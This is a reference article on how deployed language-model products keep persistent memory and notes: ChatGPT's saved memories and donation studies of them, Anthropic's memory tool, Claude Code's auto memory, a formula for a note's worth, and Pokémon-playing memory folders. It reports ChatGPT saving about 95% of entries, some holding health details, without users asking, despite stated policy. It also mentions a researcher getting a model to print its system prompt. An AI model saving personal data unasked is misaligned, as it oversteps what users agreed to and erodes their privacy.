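# How language-model agents use persistent memory and note files in deployed products

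## What is a persistent note, and when is it worth writing?

In products built on language models, persistent memory is stored text that remains after one run of the model and that the product can show to the model in a later run. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, keeps details about its users this way. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands in a loop, keep build commands, user corrections and records of unfinished work. People write some of this text. The entries the model writes are its notes. They are hard to write well because the model has to choose what to record before it receives the later run's task.

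### Why a session starts empty

A language model computes each reply from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text it is given. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Even within a single chat, the model has no record of the conversation outside its context, so the software supplies the earlier messages again with each new one.

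A session is one run of a model, which starts with a context window that is empty except for what the product loads into it. When the session ends, its text leaves the context and none of it is stored in the weights. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the usual agent as "stateless between tasks by construction" in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state. They add that this is convenient for designers, because if the past cannot influence the present, a developer only has to check the current prompt and tool calls to know whether an agent will behave.

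Stored text gets back into the context through the harness, the software that runs a model's loop, supplies its tools and manages its context. The harness can insert the text before the model begins. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code delivers a project's instruction file as a user message after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The harness can also give the model a tool for viewing files. When the model asks to view a file, the harness adds the contents to the context. Either way, the model reads the note as new text and doesn't remember writing it.

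Loading everything a product has stored can make the model recall that information less accurately. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for the gradual decline in recall as the number of tokens in the context grows. The post attributes the decline partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs, and partly to training data in which short sequences are more common than long ones. Each loaded note therefore takes up a little of the model's attention and adds slightly to the cost of running it.

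Long sessions run into the same limit. Harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the model summarises its own message history, keeping architectural decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues from the summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. Persistent memory carries information into later sessions, but it also helps within a session that has been compacted. An instruction typed only into the chat may drop out of the summary, whereas Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, so everything in that file is restored in full.

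### Writing, loading and acting

A note helps only if three steps succeed in order. Somebody, usually the model, decides to write it. A later session loads it, or retrieves it by opening the file. Then the model in that later session acts on what it has read. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts nearly the same sequence into two equations, which in words run:

- action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)
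- new memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Here π is how the model chooses actions, R is reading from memory, and U is writing to it, including upkeep such as merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting. The equations form a loop because the agent's actions affect what it writes, which in turn affects its next actions. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

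Recording, loading and using a note can each fail separately. For example, a project may compile only with a certain build flag. The first session may discover the flag but not record it, or may record it too far down to be loaded later. Claude Code writes notes for itself, called auto memory, in a separate folder for each repository. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that folder's index, whichever comes first, so a flag on line 230 would be left out of the context. (The harness returns an error when the index grows past the limit, which gives the model a chance to shorten it.) Even if the flag is loaded, the model may not use it. Anthropic describes both instruction files and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. A user who needs certainty has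 to set up a hook, a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

The build may break because the agent wrote too little, didn't read the note, or read it and did something else. A study that reports only whether the later session succeeded therefore cannot show that the agent wrote too little.

### Four forms of persistent memory

ChatGPT memory began in April 2024 as saved memories, short entries about a user that ChatGPT keeps and shows to the model in later chats. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the model wrote these entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. With that post, OpenAI began rolling out a newer system that builds its memory in the background from many past chats.

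Anthropic's memory tool is a set of file commands that let a Claude model read and write a folder that persists between sessions. Claude only requests each operation. As Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains, the application using the tool carries it out, on storage that the application's developer controls.

A project instruction file is a text file in a code repository, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads as standing guidance. An agent can draft or extend these files, but people write most of them, so most of their lines are not notes in the strict sense.

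A progress file logs completed and remaining work so that the next session can continue a long task. In the pattern that Anthropic recommends for software projects, the first session creates the log and a feature checklist before any substantive work. Each later session reads both at the start and updates the log before it ends.

The table draws on OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's documentation, as they were in autumn 2026. Both describe how the developers intend their products to work, but include no measurements of how often they work that way.

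| Form | Who writes | What triggers writing | When the model sees it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | ChatGPT, in the chat or in the background | A user's request, a cue in the chat, or the background process | When ChatGPT judges that stored context would improve a reply | The user, through a list or through a summary that may omit details |
| Memory tool | Claude | An automatic instruction to record progress during the work | Claude views the folder before a task and opens files as it needs them | The developer who runs the storage |
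| Project instruction files | Mostly people | A repeated mistake, a review comment, a convention of the project | At the start of a session; for subfolders, when the agent works there | Anyone with access to the repository |
| Progress files | The agent | An instruction to update the log before the session ends | At the start of the next session | Anyone with access to the project's files or memory storage |

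The differences in the last column affect what outsiders can study. Researchers can collect thousands of instruction files from public repositories, but to study ChatGPT's entries they need users willing to share their own.

### A yardstick for the value of a note

A note costs something to write and something more each time a session loads it, and it pays off only in the sessions that need it. The following formula is this reference's own device, and no product computes it. Over N later sessions, a note is worth

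**N(p·b − r) − w − h**

- p is the chance that a given session needs the note
- b is the saving when it does
- r is the cost of loading the note into one session
- w is the cost of writing it
- h is the harm to expect, over all N sessions, if the note misleads

Tokens serve as the unit throughout. Under-writing means leaving out a note whose value is positive. Over-writing means writing notes whose value is negative. (It never refers to erasing old text, for which the word here is "replacing".)

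A low-value note does little to help later sessions. A redundant note has a b close to zero because the session would have had the information anyway, and a trivial note helps hardly any sessions. A vague or incomplete note saves only part of b because the model has to work out the rest, and a stale note saves nothing and adds to h. Writing a low-value note is not always over-writing. For example, a five-token entry that saves twenty tokens in half of all sessions is a poor note, but it still saves slightly more tokens than it uses.

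Two invented notes show how the terms weigh against each other. Suppose a project has 50 sessions ahead of it, neither note ever misleads, and writing a note costs as many tokens as the note is long. The first note records the build flag. It takes 60 tokens and saves 4,000 tokens of failed attempts in 20% of sessions:

50 × (0.20 × 4,000 − 60) − 60 = **+36,940 tokens**

The second is an overview of the repository. It takes 1,500 tokens and saves 500 tokens of looking around in 10% of sessions:

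50 × (0.10 × 500 − 1,500) − 1,500 = **−74,000 tokens**

An agent that omits the flag is under-writing, and an agent that writes the overview is over-writing. The flag would save as many tokens as it uses even if only 1.6% of sessions needed it. Even if every session needed the overview, loading it would use more tokens than it saved, for a net loss of 51,500. Writing the note hardly affects either total, because the agent uses w tokens once and r tokens fifty times, so length matters most for text that every session loads.

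A note that is rarely useful can still be worth writing if sessions open it only when they need it. Suppose a 1,500-token guide to database migrations saves 10,000 tokens in 10% of sessions. If all 50 sessions load it, its net value is 50 × (1,000 − 1,500) − 1,500 = −26,500 tokens. If the guide instead has its own file and a 20-token line in an index that every session loads, only the 10% of sessions that need the guide load it in full. Its net value is then 50 × (0.10 × 8,500 − 20) − 1,520 = +39,980 tokens. Claude Code's auto memory has this layout, with one file per memory and an index that loads at the start. The gain depends on the model recognising from the index line when it needs the guide. If it does so only half the time, the value falls to 18,730 tokens.

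The assumption that h is zero is the least realistic part of the example. In OpenAI's *Dreaming* post, a user who has returned home from Singapore asks for takeaway food that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT relies on a stale memory and recommends places in Singapore. OpenAI chose this exchange to advertise its newer system, so it shows that a stale entry can cause such a mistake, but not how often this happens. The user gets one useless reply and can see the mistake at once. Ding and colleagues describe a less visible case, in which a months-old summary overrides newer evidence because it "retrieves more strongly".

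Even the note about the build flag can go out of date. Suppose the project changes its flag after 25 sessions and nobody corrects the note. The note saves 20,000 tokens in the first 25 sessions, and writing and loading it takes 3,060 tokens over all 50. On average, five of the last 25 sessions will need the flag and find the wrong one. If each of those five wastes more than 3,388 tokens as a result, the note will have done more harm than good, even though it was clearly worth writing at the time.

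### Why the terms are hard to measure

The agent has to estimate p before it has anything to base the estimate on. Anthropic writes in the summary of an engineering post on agent memory that Claude has to decide "what's worth remembering before it knows what's next". Claude Code's auto memory leaves the estimate to the model, which saves a note if it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation and skips anything it could derive from the code. The second rule, which concerns b, is easier to apply because the model can check the repository immediately.

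The yardstick is hard to apply to rare facts. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week of repeated summaries, the instruction is gone and the agent calls the database. Du says this imagined case mirrors reported failures in deployed chatbots and coding assistants. Here p is tiny and b is enormous, so their product is highly uncertain. Tokens are also a poor unit for that product, because the tokens an agent spends repairing a damaged database account for only a small part of the harm.

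N and b also change over time. A project may end next week or run for years, and a better model may not need the note's help. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own" and that these assumptions go stale as models improve. A note that corrects an older model's habit goes stale in the same way, and Claude Code's audit command for instruction files looks for such instructions.

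Writing too many notes is easier to detect than writing too few, because anyone who opens the folder can count the redundant entries and measure their length. If the agent never wrote down the build flag, a later session rediscovers it, spends its 4,000 tokens and finishes, and the transcript looks like ordinary work. A reader would notice the missing note only if they knew that an earlier session had already found the flag. Surveys of existing memory files will therefore tend to reveal excess or bad notes rather than missing ones, regardless of which problem is more common.

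Experiments can avoid this problem. A researcher plants a fact in one session, builds a later session that needs it, and compares runs with and without the note. Du reports a result of this general type from MemoryArena, a benchmark of simulated tasks that span several sessions and depend on each other. Agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for a baseline that relied on a long context alone. This gap suggests that b can be large, but the result can't be used to estimate p in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers made the later tasks depend on the earlier ones.

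## What does ChatGPT save about its users, and who decides?

ChatGPT mostly decides for itself what to save about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied saved memories in chat histories that ordinary users had downloaded and donated. In both datasets, about 95% of the entries followed a message in which a keyword search found no request to remember anything. Neither study checked whether the entries helped in later chats.

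### How the "bio" tool saves a memory

ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio", just as it calls other tools to run code or make an image. If a user asks for a dinner recipe and mentions that she is a vegetarian, the model may send the tool a line of text recording this. The tool stores the line and returns the confirmation "model set context updated", and the model then answers the user. The model can also use the tool to change or delete an entry.

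ChatGPT includes the stored lines in the system prompt of later chats. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's post from spring 2025, describes them as a numbered list of dated entries. According to the post, the list was in the model's context whatever the chat was about, and the model didn't look up entries as it needed them.

ChatGPT can save a memory when the user asks it to or without being asked. OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". The company's later descriptions are narrower. An April 2025 update on the same page defines saved memories as those "you've asked it to remember", and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives nearly the same definition. The donated histories fit the 2024 description much better.

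Users can mostly only object to a memory after ChatGPT has saved it. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown a "Memory updated" notice, from which users can open the list of saved memories and delete entries. When Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notice did not appear after every save.

### Chat history and the 2026 redesign

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a second source of memory, chat history, which doesn't depend on the bio tool. Embrace The Red's author investigated it on two accounts by asking OpenAI's o3 model to print its system prompt. For his main account, the printout included 15 entries on how he likes replies, 8 on past topics and 14 facts about him, along with everything he had typed in about 40 recent chats. He believes OpenAI writes the entries periodically, outside the chat. He also asked ChatGPT three times about one-off conversations from about a year earlier. It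 didn't know about them, which suggests it wasn't searching old chats.

A model's printout of its own prompt isn't fully reliable. One version mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened, and the author warns that other details may be wrong too. At that time, users could turn off chat history, but they had no page where they could read or edit the profile.

The background system that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026 uses more sources. According to OpenAI's help page, memory can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a memory summary. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as a past chat or email, but the list can be incomplete.

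To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and every other source that contains it. Deleting only the chat leaves any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete the chat or file that it came from.

The rollout began with paying users in the United States, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports that it later reached more countries and plans. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 the list of saved memories was no longer the default, although users could switch back to it.

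Both donation studies describe that older list. The donors downloaded their histories before June 2026, and the researchers counted only entries that passed through the bio tool. The results therefore don't cover the chat-history profile of 2025 or the current summary.

### Eighty users and 2,050 entries

Dash and colleagues used part of a larger collection of ChatGPT histories, which Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built and describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The larger collection came from 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They requested their histories under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and donated them between July 2025 and January 2026. Every donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so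 the collection leaves out casual users.

For the memory study, Dash and colleagues analysed the chat histories of 80 of these donors, most of them from the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. They searched the histories for the bio tool's confirmations. Each message in an exported history contains a reference to the message before it, so they could trace each confirmation back to the model's call to the tool, which holds the text of the entry, and then to the user's message just before the call. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the donors, in 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Some of these entries may be changes or deletions, since the same tool handles those.

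To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each save, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed a message with an explicit request, and 25 donors had made at least one such request. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% "unilaterally".

A keyword search can't quite show that. It would miss a request like "from now on, give me metric units", which asks for a lasting change without using any of the listed terms. The terms are also all English, while 30 of the 65 donors with entries wrote mainly in other languages. These 30 donors wrote about half of the messages in one of the paper's later tests. If the search missed all their requests, and they made requests as often as the English speakers did, the true share would be roughly 8%, still a small minority.

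The authors used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of the donors had health information in their entries. These percentages are rough, because when two of the authors labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. If personal data is as rare as GPT-4o's count implies, a labeller who answered "no" every time would be right more than 80% of the time.

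GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, and it agreed with the authors on this question 93% of the time. The label covers any preference, wish or goal, so most of the entries are less intimate than it sounds. Such "desires" appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14%. An assistant that learns its users' preferences will save many such entries.

Dash and colleagues treat desires and intentions as lasting and emotions as passing, and conclude from this that ChatGPT favours durable information. But a desire for cheap meal ideas may last only a week. The categories sort entries by kind of mental state, so they don't measure how soon an entry will go out of date.

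### Do the entries match what users said?

The study's best-known result on accuracy is that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what the user had said. The figure is based on word overlap, the share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's text. That text included the user's earlier saved memories, so an earlier entry could count as support for a later one. The overlap was 63% when entries were compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they were compared with the triggering message alone.

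Word overlap misses paraphrases and counts chance matches, so the paper's other main test is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

This test also counted earlier memories as part of the history. Two authors rated a sample of 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

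The two bottom rows total about 185 entries, but not all are errors. Some are based on files that the user uploaded but GPT-4o couldn't see. In one case, a user attached a file to a request for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. Other entries record a request as a fact about the user. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess. Experiments on over-broad notes, described later in this reference, test guesses like this one.

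Dash and colleagues also had three open models, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, imitate ChatGPT's note-writing. They either fine-tuned each model on about 87 examples from five users or put ten examples in its prompt. The model was then given a message and the conversation before it, and wrote the entry ChatGPT might have saved. Similarity to ChatGPT's real entries averaged roughly 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same content, and the researchers rated about 80% of the imitations they checked as highly similar.

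The imitators learned what an entry should contain but not when to save one, and wrote an entry for every message. Comparing their entries with ChatGPT's still helps to show what ChatGPT doesn't save. Of the imitators' entries, 32% to 35% contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT may therefore be slightly less likely to save sensitive facts, although a difference this small could come from flaws in the imitation.

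The authors used the same models to build Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, it would turn a user's statement that they need to quit cannabis into a general question about strategies for quitting. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of 36 rewordings to be less revealing than the originals. The authors didn't test whether ChatGPT would save fewer memories as a result.

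### The study of health privacy

Zaman and Hoque asked how much health information reaches ChatGPT's memory. Their 1,057 donors came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, joined through the paid-task site Clickworker, and donated their histories in February 2026. Dash and colleagues used a different site and mostly different countries, so there is no sign that the two studies share any data. (Dash and colleagues do count five donors from other countries, which they don't name.)

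The two studies differ more in their data than in their methods. Zaman and Hoque also took entries from the bio tool and searched the user's previous message for requests, but they added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They found no request for 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates and classed those as automatic. The first study's result is therefore unlikely to have depended on its English word list or on a small group of American and European users. Both searches would still miss requests worded in ways the researchers did not expect.

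The health figures are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, labelled 41% of the updates as health disclosures. Of these, 62% were details such as age, gender or occupation, and another 17% were habits such as diet or exercise. The same model gave 82% of all updates the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserve for text with no personal health data. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 updates labelled as health disclosures must have received that score, so the two labels contradict each other in more than half of those cases. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions, patient identifiers and named clinics or doctors account for 515 updates, or 7% of all updates.

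Zaman and Hoque found that symptoms make up 16% of the health disclosures in ChatGPT conversations but 4% of those in its memory. Stigmatised conditions fall from 8% to 5%, and high-risk content is 3.6% in both. They argue that memory selectively turns temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits, but these totals don't show such a selection.

Their concern is stronger for individual entries. In one example, whose details the authors altered for privacy, ChatGPT saved a dry cough and an evening fever as current facts about the user. Such an entry is out of date as soon as the user recovers. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless a user asked, so by that standard ChatGPT shouldn't save such an entry on its own.

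### How often ChatGPT writes a memory

Dash and colleagues found 2,050 entries for 22,971 messages, a rate of 8.9%, or about one entry for every eleven messages. This is an upper estimate because it includes all the entries the researchers found but leaves out messages from conversations in which ChatGPT saved nothing. The selection also favours long conversations, which give ChatGPT more opportunities to save something. The selected conversations average 22 messages, while Karnam and colleagues report an average of 6 for the whole collection.

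The rate across all conversations must be much lower. The 300 donors in the full collection wrote about 826,000 messages. If the 80 donors were typical, they wrote about 220,000 messages, and ChatGPT saved an entry after 0.9% of them. Zaman and Hoque give totals for all of their donors' conversations, so their data don't require this assumption.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
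| Donors | 80, of whom 65 had entries | 1,057, of whom 766 had entries |
| Entries or updates | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Share after an explicit request | 4% | 4.64% |
| User messages counted | 22,971, from conversations with an entry | 1,086,489, from all conversations |
| Entries per 100 messages | 8.9 | 0.65 |

The rate of 0.65 per 100 messages is probably too low for users who had memory switched on, because histories may include messages from before OpenAI launched the feature, and some donors may have turned it off. Zaman and Hoque also seem to have combined the entries from each conversation. If 7,051 is a count of conversations rather than entries, and each held 1.9 entries as in the first study, the rate would be 1.3 per 100. ChatGPT probably saved something after about one message in a hundred.

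### Whether the automatic entries are worth keeping

An entry that nobody asked for can still be useful. Few people would think to write "remember that I'm vegetarian", but the fact improves every later recipe. Suppose an entry adds 20 tokens to every chat and avoids 400 tokens of explanation and correction in each chat that needs it. Ignoring the few tokens used to write it, the entry is worth having if more than one chat in twenty needs it. A list that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely without being asked could contain mostly useful entries like this or mostly clutter.

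Some of the entries Dash and colleagues print look trivial. One records that a user compared their hair to a basket of bananas, and another that a user had learned what a Gantt chart is. These examples were chosen to illustrate categories, so they don't show how common such entries are. It can also be hard to judge an entry without knowing the user. ChatGPT noted that one person had reversed the Senate's power to dissolve the House in "their model". This would be irrelevant to most chats, but someone who spends months designing a political system might need it every day.

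Neither study counted duplicates. In Dash and colleagues' data, word overlap rises from 70% to 84% when the comparison includes memories from the user's other conversations. Saving the same facts repeatedly, updating old entries, or using similar wording for different facts would each produce a rise like this.

Most of the evidence on stale entries comes from OpenAI, which was promoting a replacement system. The company said in June 2026 that saved memories tended to go stale, and Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes it as saying they could also contradict one another. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's own tests, in which the right answer depends on how much time has passed. The 2025 system, which combined saved memories with the first background process, scored 52.2%, and the 2026 system scored 75.1%. Because OpenAI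 built these tests around facts that change, they don't show how often stale entries cause problems in ordinary chats.

Users' published complaints are mostly about chat history and its successor. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with an added sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place he had mentioned in earlier chats. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out a location from a photograph, because ChatGPT had already given the model his location. In both cases, the saved information was true but unnecessary for the task. Willison preferred the older list because he could read it and delete entries, although he thought the hidden profile was well edited when he got ChatGPT to print it.

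Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, citing the magazine t3n, raises a different complaint about the current system. It gives the example of a user who looks up repair guides for a week, after which ChatGPT treats them as a DIY enthusiast. These anecdotes show how a memory can go wrong, but not how often, since people rarely write articles about a memory that helped.

Irrelevant details like these in saved memories probably do more harm because ChatGPT can bring them up where they don't belong than because they take up tokens. The 65 donors with entries had 32 each on average. At 20 tokens per entry, that adds only 640 tokens to each chat.

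### Facts that ChatGPT didn't save

The donation studies, like other surveys of existing notes, reveal little about missing notes. Fifteen of the 80 donors in the first study and 291 of the 1,057 in the second had no entries. Zaman and Hoque suggest that some of their donors without entries had switched memory off. Some donors' chats may also have contained nothing worth saving, or ChatGPT may have failed to save something it should have.

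Even with memory on, ChatGPT could fail to save a fact because its memory list was full. BGR reported in 2025 that the list had a fixed capacity and that users had to delete old entries to make room. That October, OpenAI started managing the space automatically for paying users, according to an announcement in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*.

The imitation models of Dash and colleagues offer an indirect measure of what ChatGPT left out of its memories. The researchers matched each imitated entry with the most similar real memory, averaged the similarities and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 0 would mean that the real memories covered everything in the imitated ones. The score was about 0.46, compared with about 0.1 for what the real memories added to the imitated ones. Much of what users wrote therefore had no close match in memory. Any selective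 list would leave things out, and the score doesn't measure whether the omitted information would have been useful.

OpenAI's test of factual recall is better evidence that the old list held too little. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT scored 41.5% with the saved memories of 2024, 67.9% after OpenAI added chat history, and 82.8% with the 2026 system. OpenAI compares the first version to a person who "took a few notes" and forgot everything else. Saved memories were already in the system prompt, so a failure to load them is unlikely to explain many of the wrong answers. The scores don't show whether ChatGPT failed to save a fact or saved it and failed to use it. Like the MemoryArena result, they also don't measure how often users need an old fact.

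The donated histories could help answer that question. They include the chats that followed each entry, so researchers could count how often people had to repeat a fact that ChatGPT hadn't saved. Researchers could also rerun later prompts with and without an entry. The same approach would be harder for the 2026 system because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries.

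## What do Claude models write when they are given a memory folder?

Claude models with a memory folder write whole files, whereas ChatGPT's bio tool stored single entries in a list. In Anthropic's published examples, an early model mostly recorded what it had come across, and a later model recorded what to do differently next time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's documentation, benchmark runs, and games its staff had Claude play. Unlike the donated ChatGPT histories, it doesn't show what Claude typically writes for ordinary users.

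### How the memory tool works

The memory tool gives Claude six commands for working with a folder named /memories. Developers' applications carry out the commands, and the table lists the behaviour Anthropic recommends.

| Command | What it does | What causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| view | Lists the files in a folder with their sizes, or shows the text of a file | The path doesn't exist |
| create | Writes a new file | A file with that name already exists |
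| str_replace | Replaces one passage in a file, or deletes it | The passage is missing or occurs more than once |
| insert | Adds text after a given line | The file or the line doesn't exist |
| delete | Removes a file, or a folder and everything in it | The path doesn't exist |
| rename | Renames or moves a file or folder | The new name is already in use |

An application might keep a separate folder for each user, or store the text in a database. Two sessions share notes only if the application connects both to the same store.

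Suppose a company uses Claude to help answer customers. In one session, an employee asks Claude to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email. (The request comes from Anthropic's documentation, but the rest of the example is invented.) Claude views the folder, finds nothing about Acme, and calls "create" with the file name acme_corp.txt and one line of text. The application saves the file and returns a confirmation.

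A week later, another employee asks for help with a support ticket from Acme. Claude views the folder first because Anthropic includes an instruction to do so with the tool. The list shows only file names and sizes, so Claude has to judge from the name that acme_corp.txt is relevant. It opens the file, reads about the preference, and drafts an email instead of suggesting a phone call. If Claude had saved the same line in a file named notes.txt, among thirty other files, it might not have found it in the second session.

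If Acme later decides that it prefers phone calls, Claude can correct the line with "str_replace", which edits one file at a time. If an earlier session had also recorded the preference in a second file, that copy would now be out of date, and a later session might open it instead.

Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that Claude hasn't opened for a long time. This removes clutter, but it could also remove a very valuable note that is rarely needed, such as Du's imagined rule against ever calling the production database directly. The time since a file was last opened roughly indicates how often sessions need it, but not how much it helps when they do.

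### What notes add to a long search

Developers can combine the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool calls and their results from the context as it approaches its token limit. A search agent might read a long web page, write the one useful figure to a file, and keep searching. Context editing later clears the page, but the agent can still look up the figure in the file. Anthropic also suggests using the memory tool with compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation, so that important details don't depend on the summary.

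Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a test on an internal set of agentic search tasks, in which the model plans and runs its own searches. Context editing, which clears old text, improved performance over the baseline by 29% alone and by 39% with the memory tool. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool improved on context editing alone by about 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08), so most of the gain came from context editing. Anthropic didn't publish the scores, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement from adding the tool was chance.

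BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark in which an agent answers hard questions by searching a collection of documents. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a memory folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on this benchmark from 60.4% to 67.2%, reducing errors by about one-sixth. Both scores come from the same model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gain.

The questions in search benchmarks are usually unrelated, so Claude probably gained by rereading notes it had written earlier on the same question. These tests are therefore better evidence that notes help during a long task than that they help in a later session. Within a task, the model can choose notes that serve its current goal, without predicting what a later session will need.

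The same post compares how well models work from compaction summaries on BrowseComp, a related benchmark of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember.

Another possible explanation is that the Opus models are better at searching, in which case they would gain more from any method that lets them search for longer. The post also mentions that in another agent, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit. If it did so on BrowseComp, a larger budget wouldn't have helped even if its summaries were good.

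### What Claude Code saves for itself

Claude Code's auto memory is a more specialised memory folder. It is on by default when Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. The folder stays on that machine, so a colleague working on the same repository doesn't see the notes. Anthropic lists four kinds of note that Claude saves:

- **User:** the user's role, expertise and working preferences
- **Feedback:** corrections from the user and approaches that the user has confirmed
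- **Project:** current work, deadlines and decisions that Claude can't work out from the code or its history
- **Reference:** where to find information outside the project, such as in an issue tracker

According to Anthropic, Claude does not save something every session, so a session without a new note may be working as intended. The documentation doesn't give a figure for how often Claude saves a note. Users can easily check what Claude saves, because the interface displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories" and they can open, edit and delete the files. Claude Code also records when Claude last changed a note, which helps Claude judge in a later session whether the note is still current.

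Anthropic changed its description of what belongs in these notes during 2026. The June version of *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, code style preferences and workflow habits as things Claude saved. By autumn, the documentation described Claude as skipping anything it can derive from the code, including architecture and debugging fixes, and anything the project's CLAUDE.md file already covers.

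The rule may also exclude some useful notes, because information that Claude can derive can still take work to derive. The build flag in the earlier example was worth noting even though a later session could find it by trial and error. If Claude treats such a flag as derivable from the code, it will follow the rule and still record too little. Anthropic's answer is for users to put build commands in CLAUDE.md, but this depends on someone noticing that the command is missing.

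Fixed categories may also keep out useful notes that don't fit them. In the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Martin (2026), a member of Anthropic's technical staff, reported that models performed worse when developers prescribed in too much detail which types of memory to save. He recommended giving the model general tools and letting it organise its own notes. Claude Code's four categories are broad, so they may not cause this problem.

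### Two memory folders from a Pokémon game

Anthropic's most detailed example of what Claude writes comes from Pokémon, a role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Playing it takes thousands of steps, far more than fit in one context window, so a model depends on notes. *Agent Harness Design* compares the memory folders of two models after 14,000 steps.

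Claude Sonnet 3.5, playing Pokémon, had written 31 files but was still in the second town. Anthropic says it had recorded what the game's characters said "rather than what mattered". Two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Anthropic prints one of them, which takes three lines to record that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars and that only Weedle has poison. The next line calls this information "crucial for future encounters and battles", and the last is a reminder to seek healing if a Pokémon is poisoned.

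Claude Opus 4.6 had written 10 files, organised into directories, and had earned three badges. One file contained lessons from its own failures. Anthropic prints four of them:

- Knock out a Bellsprout quickly with the move Bite, before it can put the player's Pokémon to sleep.
- The bag holds only 20 items, so discard unneeded ones before entering a dungeon.
- In mazes with spinning tiles, different entry points lead to different places, so try them all.
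- On one basement floor, a wall is solid at all 20 positions from x = 9 to x = 28.

The last lesson is labelled with step 14,557, so the two folders may not come from exactly the same point in the game.

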